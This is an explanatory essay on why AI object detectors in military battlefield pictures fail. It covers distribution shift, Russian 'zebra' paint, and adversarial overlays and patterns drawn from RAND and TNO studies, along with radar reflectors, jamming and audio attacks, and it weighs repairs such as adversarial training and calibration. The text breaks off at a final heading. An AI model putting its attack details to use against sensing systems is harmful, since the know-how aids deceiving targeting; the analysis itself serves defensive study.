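# Why single AI sensors fail on the battlefield, and whether combining them keeps the picture reliable under deception

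## Sensors, trained models and the battlefield picture

A battlefield picture is a shared, continually updated account of what is where, which commanders use to decide how to act. Military texts also call it a "battlespace picture" or "common operational picture". Militaries were building such pictures from many sources at once before digital computers existed. In CEPA's *The Heart of War*, David Kirichenko, a journalist who covers the war in Ukraine, cites the British air operations rooms of the Battle of Britain, where staff combined reports from radar, human observers and gun batteries into a single display.

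People read every instrument in those rooms. Today a trained model, a program that has learned from labelled examples to recognise objects, often does the first reading. A sensor combined with such a model is an AI sensor, which takes in data and produces a report such as "tank, here, 94 percent". AI sensors tend to be brittle, meaning that they perform well under the conditions of their training but can fail suddenly outside them, and an enemy can deliberately try to cause such failures. The usual proposal is sensor fusion, which combines data or reports from several sensors into one estimate. The reasoning is that a trick that works on a camera will probably not work on a radar. It is harder to say whether the picture stays reliable when the enemy knows about the radar too, and engineers and analysts disagree about this.

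Armed forces already fight with such pictures. The Pentagon's main system is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals, according to Palantir's public demonstrations as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran, or some 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) quotes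 an American officer at an exercise in Morocco as saying that one decision there took three minutes, where five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours; a human still approved the target. These figures measure volume and speed, but not how often the picture was right.

### From signal to map symbol

Suppose a drone flies over an enemy truck at the edge of a wood. The drone's camera records the reflected sunlight as a grid of numbers. A model has to find a region of the grid that probably contains an object (detection) and then assign the object to a category, such as "truck" (classification). Software also has to work out where that region lies on the ground from the drone's position and camera angle, so a navigation error can put a correctly recognised truck in the wrong field.

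Ukrainian forces share their battlefield picture through software called Delta. In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes how detections reach the shared map. A model called Avengers scans the connected drone video and flags probable vehicles. A human operator reviews each cue and classifies the object only as far as the evidence supports, perhaps as "howitzer" or just as "unknown". The operator then publishes it to a map layer with coordinates, time, imagery and source. Ukrainian crews also see coloured frames on live video, according to The Star's *How software is reshaping war* (2026): green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where the two are hard to tell apart.

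Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Avengers identifies 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment, taking about 2.2 seconds per item. That percentage covers only equipment visible in the processed video, so a truck hidden under a tarpaulin in the trees does not count as a failure. The figure also does not measure how often the model flags a vehicle that is not there.

If a second drone then films a truck a little further down the road, it may or may not be the same truck. Deciding which reports from different sensors or times belong to the same object is called data association, and the resulting running estimate of an object's position, motion and identity over time is called a track. Software typically uses each object's last known position and speed to predict where it could be by now, then compares the new report with the tracks whose predicted area it falls into. A good match updates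 the track, and a report that matches nothing starts a new one.

Deciding whether two detections show the same vehicle quickly gets harder as the time between them grows. At 30 kilometres an hour, a truck covers 250 metres in half a minute and 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, and on a busy road there may be dozens of trucks within that distance. A wrong decision counts one vehicle as two or two as one, and this can happen even when every detection was correct.

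In Delta, people seem to do much of this matching, as crews and analysts attach new observations to an existing object on the map. *Delta, cea mai puternică armă a Ucrainei*, a report by the Romanian channel Digi24, recounts a scene from the New York Times in which an officer selects a red diamond that marks a Russian howitzer. A window opens showing when the gun was first detected, how many times it has been attacked and which units attacked it. The next crew can tell from this history whether the gun still needs attention, but any mistakes in the history also pass to that crew.

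### What the sensors measure

Delta's inputs include drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images, according to NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*. Combining them is appealing because they rely on quite different physics.

A daylight camera records reflected visible light. Its images show fine detail, shape and colour, and people find them easy to check. The camera fails in darkness and deep shadow, or when cloud, fog, smoke or leaves block its view.

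A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, mostly at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 micrometres (visible light lies below 0.8). It works without sunlight, and a running engine stands out strongly against cool ground. But it depends on thermal contrast, and a truck that has stood all night with its engine off may be nearly the same temperature as the soil. Around dawn and dusk, objects warm and cool at different rates, so a vehicle and its background can pass through the same apparent temperature and the outline fades. Heavy rain and thick fog absorb much of the radiation before it reaches the camera.

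Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the strength and phase of the echoes, phase being the position of the returning wave within its cycle. It needs the motion to produce a sharp image. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a one-metre antenna has a beam about 1.5 kilometres wide at a range of 50 kilometres, far too coarse to show a truck. A computer combines the echoes collected along 750 metres of flight to get roughly the sharpness of a 750-metre antenna, enough to separate objects about a metre apart. The radar works at night and through cloud. But hills cast radar shadows, dense foliage scatters the shorter wavelengths, and fences, wrecks and farm machinery return strong echoes, as vehicles do. The calculation is also based on a stationary scene, so a moving truck appears smeared or in the wrong place.

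Radio interception can detect a target only when it transmits, so it cannot find a unit that keeps radio silence. A receiver measures the frequency, strength, timing and direction of a signal, and two or more receivers can locate the transmitter by crossing their bearings or comparing arrival times. Interception can reveal a command post hidden from cameras under camouflage nets. Hills, reflections and crowded frequencies degrade it, and it locates only the antenna, which a careful crew sets up some way from the vehicle.

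The natural weaknesses differ, then, but they overlap as well. Night stops only the daylight camera. Thick woodland hampers three of the four.

### Misses, false alarms and confidence

A sensor commits a miss (a false negative) when it does not report a real target, and a false alarm (a false positive) when it reports a target that is not there. The model gives each possible object a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system reports only objects that score above a set threshold. This threshold partly determines which error is more common, because lowering it leads to fewer misses and more false alarms.

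A score of "94 percent" can be read as a probability only if about 94 out of every hundred reports with that score turn out to be correct. Engineers can test this on recorded data, but the result holds only for conditions similar to the recordings, so they cannot assume it for a new landscape or a new kind of camouflage.

Take three sensors of different kinds that watch the same ground. Each detects a real vehicle with probability 0.90, and each reports a vehicle at an empty spot with probability 0.01. (The numbers are invented for simplicity; no fielded system stands behind them.) A single sensor of this kind seems rather good. Let it examine 10,000 spots of which 100 hold a vehicle:

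- It reports 90 of the 100 vehicles and misses 10.
- It raises a false alarm at 1 percent of the 9,900 empty spots, which makes 99.
- Of its 189 reports, 90 are true, or about 48 percent.

More than half the symbols on the map would be wrong. If 1,000 of the 10,000 spots held vehicles, the same sensor would give 900 true reports and 90 false ones, and about 91 percent of the symbols would be right. The accuracy of the picture therefore depends on how rare the targets are as well as on the sensor, and military vehicles are rare in most places. This is a large part of why engineers want a second and third sensor even when no enemy is trying to deceive them. How much the extra sensors help depends on whether the sensors make their mistakes at the same spots.

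### Hiding real things and showing false ones

An opponent can cause misses by hiding real things and false alarms by showing false ones. The CIA's *Communist Defense Aerial Surveillance*, an article on aerial reconnaissance from the Vietnam War, calls both "deception" and distinguishes concealment, which uses the surroundings as they are; camouflage, which alters how an object appears from the air; and dummy decoys, which simulate objects or activity to draw attention from the real ones. In *Sensing & Counter-Sensing* (2025), the U.S. Army also expects adversaries to do both, through "masking and false narratives", and lists "assured sensing", the ability to overcome such deception, among its goals.

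Hiding real targets and creating false ones are separate aims, but enough false targets will hide a real one because nobody has time to check them all. Radar chaff worked this way in the Second World War. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped bundles of metallised paper strips, code-named Window. The strips were about 27 centimetres long, half the wavelength of the German radars that directed guns and fighters, so each one reflected the radar's signal strongly. A drifting bundle gave an echo like a bomber's, and the screens filled with these echoes even though the radars were working properly. The RAF lost 12 of 791 aircraft, a much smaller share than on earlier raids on the city.

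German engineers responded by having the same radars also measure the Doppler effect, the frequency shift in echoes from moving objects, to separate fast aircraft from slow foil. The air force also added another sensor by sending up more fighters whose pilots searched by eye. In June 1944 the British used Window for the opposite purpose, to make German coastal radars show invasion fleets where there were none. Bombers flew slowly advancing circuits over the Channel and dropped strips in a steady pattern.

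The American sensor network in Laos is a less clear case. It was meant to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route from North Vietnam to the war in the South. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), it had some 20,000 battery-powered sensors, mostly acoustic or seismic and mostly dropped from aircraft. Other aircraft circled day and night to relay the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers stored the position of every sensor. Analysts could work out a convoy's direction and speed, in effect a track, from a sequence of activations. Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, set off the seismic sensors. The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors and tried to trigger false reports from others by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees, since one type of sensor detected sweat and urine chemically.

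Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, call the project "at best, mildly successful" and say the enemy spoofed it easily. The evidence that it was easy to spoof is thin. An enthusiasts' website, The Ho Chi Minh Trail, repeats claims that soldiers moved the sensors or drove trucks in circles around them, but notes that these claims are unverified. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the US Air Force's official history, concludes that the bombing campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy. But in his preface he attributes this to the jungle, North Vietnamese resilience, the limits of the technology and poor information about the trail, and does not mention false signals.

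There is good evidence that deception was attempted, but not of how well it worked. The Americans had little means of finding out, because they could not go and look. The Air Force reported 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the 1970–71 dry season. Senate staff remarked that this was more than the US embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent, but a later Air Force historian found the claims roughly in line with North Vietnam's truck imports. These figures cover air strikes in general, and the published data do not give the share of strikes that began with a ground sensor.

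### Two ways of combining sensors

In report-level fusion, each sensor produces its own report, and a rule or a person then combines the reports. Suppose the camera's model reports "tank, 94 percent" at the edge of the wood, the radar's model reports "vehicle, 80 percent" at the same place, and the thermal camera's model reports nothing. A rule that requires detections from two of the three sensors would put a vehicle on the map. The operators at the centre in Thailand did something similar by hand when they switched on a microphone on the trail because an ignition detector beside it had tripped. Delta's users combine reports when an electronic warfare team identifies a transmitter and attaches that finding to an object that a video analyst could identify only as a vehicle.

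Learned fusion replaces the separate conclusions with a single answer from one neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations whose settings come from training. The network takes in data or internal features from several sensors. Training might use thousands of scenes recorded by both camera and radar, and adjust the settings so that a faint dark patch in the image counts for little by itself but for a lot when the radar picks up a strong echo from the same spot.

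Report-level fusion also discards weak evidence. In that example, if the threshold is 0.5 and all three models score the same spot 0.4, none of them reports anything and the rule has nothing to combine, though three weak scores at one place may deserve attention. A learned network can use those scores. But an operator with three separate reports can see that the thermal camera disagreed and ask why, while a learned network outputs "vehicle, 88 percent", and finding out which sensor that number came from takes extra work.

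## How a single AI sensor fails, and how far it can be repaired

The example sensor detects 90 percent of vehicles and raises false alarms at 1 percent of empty spots, whatever the scene, but a real AI sensor's rates change with the scene. Suppose the opponent repaints the 100 vehicles among the 10,000 spots and the detection rate drops to 30 percent (an invented figure), while the false alarm rate stays the same. The map then shows 30 true symbols and 99 false ones, so the share of symbols that are true falls from 48 to 23 percent. The screen looks much the same as before, even though the map now misses 60 more vehicles.

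Drops like this can occur when the scene differs from the training data, an opponent computes a pattern that makes the model err, or something corrupts the signal before it reaches the model. Models also often assign high confidence to their wrong answers, which makes the drop hard to notice.

### Scenes unlike the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It causes trouble when the model has learned to rely on features that then change. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian specialist in autonomous systems, explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that developers train an algorithm on a very large number of labelled images, and it learns to link colours, patterns, textures and gradients to the labels. If nearly all the Russian trucks in those images are forest green and carry a painted Z, the model may rely partly on the green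 and the Z to identify a truck. A person would treat both as incidental, but the training images contain little that would separate them from the truck itself.

An early military example is a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021 (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time.

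The 90 percent in the headline was the model's own confidence. Simpson gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and his account does not show which change caused the drop. It does show that a model that had seemed to work can fail after a change an analyst would think minor.

The obvious repair is to collect images of the new conditions and retrain the AI on them. Companies that build self-driving cars do this routinely, but they can photograph pedestrians from any angle. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very few pictures of a Chinese or Russian missile from other angles, according to Defense One. Some researchers therefore generate artificial training images from the real ones.

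Public collections of military vehicle images are still small. The collection in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) covers 15 vehicle types with 24 training images each, but has camouflaged examples of only seven. Multispectral camouflage, which is meant to work beyond visible light as well, appears in 69 images of four types. Most of the camouflaged pictures are close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle remains clearly visible. The camouflage mainly makes it hard to tell similar types apart, which matters a great deal when they include the Leopard 2, a tank used by Ukraine, and the T-90, a tank used by Russia.

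### The striped trucks of 2026

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks with bold white stripes began to appear on Telegram. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified at least two designs, one of fairly straight zebra lines and one of leaf-like swirls, both extending over the wheels and tyres. The patterns resemble the dazzle paint that the Royal Navy put on its ships in the First World War so that German submarine crews would misjudge a ship's range and course.

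The available accounts of the paint's purpose come from Russian military bloggers and foreign analysts. One blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks far behind the front. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article, quotes him and James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, who thinks the purpose is "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting".

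It is reasonable to expect the paint to have some effect. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that it pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the training images. In a loosely similar case, Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of parked bombers in August 2023. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, but she gave no figures.

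Others doubt it, including the Russian blogger, who thought the stripes unlikely to affect modern algorithms. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone commander, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, as saying "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." He is an interested party, and the article offers no data to support him. A stronger objection is that many drones carry thermal cameras, and ordinary paint does little to hide a hot engine. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, says an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes.

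The paint's effect depends largely on who is searching. A human operator watching the video will find a striped truck more easily than a green one. But if software searches and the operator sees only what it flags, the operator never sees a truck the software misses, even one they would have recognised at once. Newdick also suspects that the paint is meant for this search phase. In July most combat drones still had a human pilot, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in The Economist. But Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones this year, and software will have to take over more of the work.

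The accounts from May to July offer opinions about the stripes' effect but no measurements. Ukraine could measure it by running its detectors on recorded video of striped and plain trucks and comparing how often they miss each kind. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that it keeps adapting but would not discuss specifics. Outsiders could compare losses, but they would need to know how many striped trucks were on the road. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg. Strike footage leaves out every truck that the drones failed to find, so video of a burning striped truck shows only that the paint does not always protect it.

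In June UNITED24 Media also reported that Russia was disguising supply trucks as civilian vehicles. A civilian disguise can deceive both a human operator and a model. The change may mean that the stripes had worked less well than hoped, or that Russian units were trying several methods at once.

If the stripes do work, Ukraine can retrain its models. Humphreys estimates that this takes thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint, after which the Russians can change the design and the cycle starts again. Paint costs less than labelled images, but someone has to paint every truck separately, while one software update can go to every drone. Once a model has learned the pattern, the stripes can even make a truck easier to find, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

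This last possibility risks causing false alarms. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warns in Modern Ghana that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that merely resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. De Cubber similarly says that a model trained to recognise military buses should not put school buses in the same category. Training a model to miss fewer strangely painted vehicles can therefore make it flag more harmless ones, endangering the people inside. Some weapon makers allow for their models' limits. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by Air Force Times recommends autonomous targeting for large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

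### Patterns computed against a model

As far as anyone outside Russia can tell, the zebra stripes are guesswork. The paint looks unfamiliar, which may or may not be enough to fool a model. An adversarial pattern, by contrast, is calculated to fool a particular kind of model.

Training a model means adjusting its internal settings, the weights, to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image instead, so that the loss goes up. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

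x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, a list of pixel brightness values, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

Changes too faint to notice can greatly alter an image classifier's score when thousands of them push it in the same direction. In a toy model, the score for "truck" is a weighted sum of the image's numbers, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If the attacker shifts each number by 8/255, about 3 percent of the full range, in the direction that lowers the score, the score drops by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random noise of the same strength raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so it typically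 moves the score by only about 0.02.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested how much an attacker needs to know. They used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 small images in ten categories, including cars, ships and dogs. They trained a simple neural network that classified 73 percent of the images correctly, then attacked it with different amounts of information. An attacker without the model itself trained a substitute, computed the attack on that, and used the result on the real model.

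| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8 percent |
| Its training data and its design | 10 percent |
| Its training data only | 16 percent |
| Its design only | 15 percent |
| Neither | 18 percent |

Random guessing among ten equally common categories would be right 10 percent of the time, so all five attacks left the model close to useless. Keeping the model and its data secret from the attacker raised accuracy by at most ten percentage points. When the attacker also had to work with blurred training images, accuracy rose another two points, to 20 percent.

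These figures probably overstate what an uninformed attacker could do to a military system. The attacker in these tests could alter every pixel digitally, the network was much weaker than the public models of the time, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the images in CIFAR-10 may be so alike that any substitute ends up close to the original. They still recommend secrecy, mainly because an attacker without the data must collect and label images and train a substitute, which takes money and time. But armies lose equipment, and a drone that lands intact behind enemy lines may contain a copy of the model, after which secrecy offers little protection.

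Zhang and colleagues tested two other defences, with discouraging results. The first divided the training data among several models, with one in use and the others held in reserve in case the enemy stole it. Models trained on a third of the data each kept only 10 to 12 percent accuracy against an uninformed attacker, compared with 18 percent for the single model. The second scrambled the pixels of every image in a secret way before passing it to the model. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by about 20 percent even when nobody attacked.

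### Military vehicles on a screen

Two years later, researchers at the Dutch institute TNO carried out a digital attack on detectors of military vehicles (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*). They used public video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a pickup truck, each driving in circles 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the camera. For each of three sets of recordings (daylight video, thermal video by day and thermal video by night), they trained a YOLOv3 detector and then computed a single faint overlay for the whole frame, intended to make the detector miss every vehicle.

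They measured the effect with mean average precision, the usual score for detectors. A report counts as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps the true position by at least half. Average precision summarises the share of the detector's reports that are correct as the confidence threshold is lowered, and mean average precision averages this over all types of object. A perfect detector scores 1, or 100 percent. The score can drop sharply while the detector still finds many vehicles, because it is not the share of vehicles found.

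An overlay that changed no pixel by more than 8/255 cut the score from 0.62 to 0.02 for thermal video by day, from 0.63 to 0.08 for thermal video by night, and from 0.70 to 0.19 for daylight video. It was computed from two of the vehicles and tested on the other seven. An overlay computed at a distance of 1,500 metres also worked at the other distances. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, as the toy model predicts.

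The detector found only 4 percent of the vehicles with the overlay at a strength of 8/255, but 72 percent at half that strength, 4/255, about as many as without any overlay. From about 9/255 upwards the overlay became easier to see, so an attacker who must also deceive a human viewer has a narrow range of usable strengths.

Transfer between recordings was weak. The overlay computed for daytime thermal video cut the score by 39 percent on nighttime thermal video and by 29 percent on daylight video, while the one computed for daylight video cut the thermal scores by 7 percent or less. These results do not show that an attack on one kind of camera cannot harm another, because each set of recordings had its own detector, so the comparison does not separate a change of camera from a change of model. The attackers also did not try to compute an overlay that worked on several detectors at once.

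The attacker also has to obtain the model, by theft, through an insider or from captured hardware, and then insert the overlay into the camera's data stream. Van Lier and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely but potentially severe. An opponent with this access could also shut the system down, but might well prefer to keep it running while it fails to report tanks. Defenders could notice the tampering because the overlay adds fine detail that camera optics would normally blur, which may make compressed video files larger than usual. A detector that suddenly reports no vehicles at all should also arouse suspicion.

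### A Jeep in the desert

Most opponents cannot reach the data stream and have to put the pattern on the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, using a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) to film a Jeep with printed patterns attached as it drove through desert and dense foliage. The test favoured the attacker, whose advantages included full knowledge of the three detectors and a pattern designed to tolerate changes of size.

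The patterns reduced detection to nearly zero in tests on a computer but did much less on the Jeep. In examples filmed from 100 feet, the detectors identified the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above roughly that height, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them. One detector also often labelled the Jeep a building when no pattern was present. It had been trained on satellite images of towns, so the desert setting introduced a distribution shift without any enemy action.

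They conclude from this that hiding something from a distant aircraft would take a pattern the size of a football field, which no truck can carry. That conclusion depends on the camera, because the pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, and a longer lens gives the same number from further away. The figure of 100 feet therefore describes one drone camera and is a poor guide to the range for a reconnaissance aircraft with a powerful telescope or an attack drone in its final approach. The more general lesson is that a detector that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels is hard to fool with printed detail, because the detail blurs away while the vehicle is still recognisable.

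Newer attack patterns are easier to mistake for ordinary camouflage. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), many earlier patterns were conspicuous or used colours that real pigments and fabrics can hardly reproduce. The paper builds patterns from a limited set of colours so that they resemble ordinary camouflage, and tests them on images of clothed people against four recent generations of the YOLO detector, versions 9 to 12. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits pictures of vehicles so that the camouflage matches the surroundings, but by its own account the method is digital and does not model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. The desert test of 2022 remains the more relevant evidence about the field until someone paints one of the newer patterns on a vehicle and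 tests it from the air.

### Repairs against adversarial patterns

The most direct repair is adversarial training, which builds the attack into the training. Before each adjustment of the weights, software searches for the small change to the training image that does the most harm, and the adjustment then teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. Ordinary training chooses the weights W that minimise the loss L(x; W). Adversarial training minimises the worst loss that any permitted change δ can cause:

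minimise over W: max L(x + δ; W), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

If the search takes ten steps per image, each round of training needs roughly eleven times the computation, though the finished model runs as fast as before. The model usually loses some accuracy on normal images, because it learns to ignore faint details that are often useful but that an attacker could forge. The protection covers the kind and strength of change used in training, so a model hardened against faint overlays may still fail on a bold printed pattern or a row of tyres. Neither RAND nor TNO tested this kind of training on its vehicle detectors, so the training's value for a military sensor is largely extrapolated from ordinary photographs.

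Zhang and colleagues suggest using the weakness that the Jeep revealed by enlarging and shrinking each image and running separate models on the different sizes, since a printed pattern is unlikely to work at all of them. They did not measure how well this works. It also multiplies the computation for each image, which is a problem for a small drone with a small battery. If the system accepts a detection from any of the models, it also accepts the false alarms of all of them. Three models that each raise false alarms independently at 1 percent of empty spots would together raise them at almost 3 percent.

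Video gives a detector many chances to find a hidden vehicle, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that hides the vehicle in one will probably hide it in the next. Van Lier and colleagues trained their detectors on only every fifteenth frame for this reason. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle in 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average if errors in different frames were independent. Zhang and colleagues think this is enough to keep an accurate track, though they note the assumption of independence. If the detector gets a new view only every half second, it finds the vehicle once every 50 seconds on average, and a truck at 30 kilometres an hour travels over 400 metres in that time.

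False alarms also accumulate over many frames. If the detector raises one at the same empty spot in 1 percent of frames, it flags that spot as often as the hidden truck. Only movement can distinguish the truck, when successive detections line up along a road at a plausible speed. Combining frames takes few resources and adds only seconds or perhaps a minute of delay, but it does little to find a truck that stands still.

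### Interference with the signal itself

An opponent can also attack the signal the sensor receives instead of the model. Jamming drowns the signal in noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Radar is vulnerable to jamming because its pulse has to travel to the target and back. The echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, while the strength of a jammer beside the target falls only with the square. Doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth and the jamming to a quarter, so the jamming becomes four times stronger relative to the echo. Synthetic aperture radar recovers part of the loss by adding up many echoes, which reinforce one another while random noise does not.

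A cheaper method is the corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back the way it came. A reflector about a foot wide can appear as bright as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in radar images, and it reached a mean average precision of 57 percent. When they added the calculated reflection of such a reflector to the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32 percent. Reflectors at random places elsewhere in the scene had no effect. After they retrained the detector on images with the reflectors, the score recovered to 56 percent.

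This is the clearest success of retraining in the study, but a narrow one. The radar images were composites, with vehicles pasted into larger scenes, and the reflections were simulated. The reflector was also in the same central position in the test as in training. The retrained detector could recover because enough of the vehicle's own echo remained visible around the bright spot. A larger reflector might cover that echo completely, and then retraining would not help, because the information would no longer be in the image. Doubling a reflector's width makes its echo about sixteen times as strong, since the echo grows with roughly the fourth power of the width.

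Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor way to hide, since a bright spot attracts attention and simple software can find it. They take electronic emitters more seriously. A digital radio frequency memory records a radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy, which can place noise or false objects anywhere in the image. To do this well, the opponent has to track the radar very precisely. Zhang and colleagues did not test such devices. The forged image can fool a human analyst as easily as a model, so retraining the model does not address the problem. Most of the possible remedies change how the radar is used, for example by changing its frequency or making another pass from a different direction, and each requires more time over the target.

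Their audio experiment compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones. A voice-recognition model identified speakers of Mandarin Chinese correctly in 82 percent of recordings. The sophisticated method, the Carlini-Wagner attack, adds carefully computed static that people cannot hear. In one demonstration the recorded words "we plan on retreating" came out of a transcription program as "continue forward". Against the voice-recognition model it did less well than some crude changes:

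- The Carlini-Wagner attack cut the accuracy to 70 percent.
- Ordinary static cut it to 56 percent.
- A lower sampling rate, meaning fewer measurements of the sound wave per second, cut it to 32 percent.
- A lower volume cut it only to 75 percent.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the Carlini-Wagner attack was made for transcription programs, and Zhang and colleagues could make it succeed every time on those. Its more practical weakness was that background noise ruined the effect when they played the altered recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. By 2021, a newer method called FAKEBOB had succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time through the air, though in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the loudspeaker.

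Crude changes are fairly simple to repair. Developers can train a model on recordings with many different sampling rates, or reduce every recording to the lowest rate, though reducing the rate discards useful detail from the good recordings. Statistical checks also clearly separated the crudely altered recordings from the normal ones, but the Carlini-Wagner recordings were much harder to tell apart. Disguising a voice does not affect the other use of radio interception, locating the transmitter, because two receivers can still take bearings on its signal.

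### High confidence in wrong answers

In the Air Force test, Simpson worried more about the sensor's 90 percent confidence than its 25 percent accuracy. An operator can work around a sensor that reports low confidence in unfamiliar scenes, but has no warning of errors when its confidence stays high.

Part of the explanation lies in how many classifiers calculate confidence. The model gives each category a score z, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

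confidence in category i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier gives an object scores of 4 for "missile launcher", 1 for "truck" and 1 for "building", its confidence in "missile launcher" is 91 percent. If every score is 10 lower, at −6, −9 and −9, the object fits none of the categories well, but the confidence is still 91 percent because the formula that converts scores into confidence depends only on the differences between them. A strange object that resembles a missile launcher slightly more than anything else can therefore receive a very high confidence, unless the developers have provided a way to reject all the categories.

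Engineers can correct confidence that is too high on average, a process called calibration. A common method divides all the scores by a constant before applying the formula. With a constant of 2, the confidence in the example drops from 91 to 69 percent. Finding the constant takes a set of labelled images and very little computation. But calibration does not fix wrong answers, and the constant is only right for conditions like those in the labelled images. To lower the Air Force model's confidence from 90 percent to match its accuracy of 25 percent, engineers would have needed labelled images from the overhead sensor, and with enough of those the Air Force could have retrained the model instead.

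Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data and sends unusual ones to a person. This works fairly well for the striped trucks, because a person recognises a truck under any paint. But the reviewers' workload grows quickly in a war zone, where burnt-out vehicles, snow and smoke are all unusual too. An adversarial pattern may also pass the check if the attacker accounts for the check when computing the pattern.

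Gross overconfidence is easy to expose where the truth is available. If 90 percent confidence were justified, the chance that three or fewer of ten checked reports were correct would be below one in 100,000. A model that is right a quarter of the time would usually get only two or three right. So ten well-chosen checks are enough, provided that somebody can go and look or has another source good enough to settle the matter. The Americans who tried to count trucks in Laos could not go and look, and they had no such source.

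### How long a repair takes

Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a software patch or a new procedure to counter a newly discovered attack on a model takes days to weeks. Sending out the updated software takes hours, and training people in a new procedure takes weeks. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, which they say depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts.

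The delay is likely to be longest for misses. A false alarm puts a symbol on the map, and sooner or later someone sends a drone to look at it, but a missed truck looks like any of the thousands of empty places on the map. In the example at the start, the sensor whose detection rate has dropped to 30 percent misses 70 vehicles among the 9,871 spots where it reports nothing. An analyst who checks those spots at random will find one missed vehicle in about 140 checks, compared with one in about 980 if the sensor were working properly. Telling a failing sensor from a healthy one this way takes hundreds of checks, and few headquarters have the people for that. A different kind of sensor can shorten the search considerably, because the analyst can start with the places where it reports a vehicle and the camera does not.

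## Three views of the remedy

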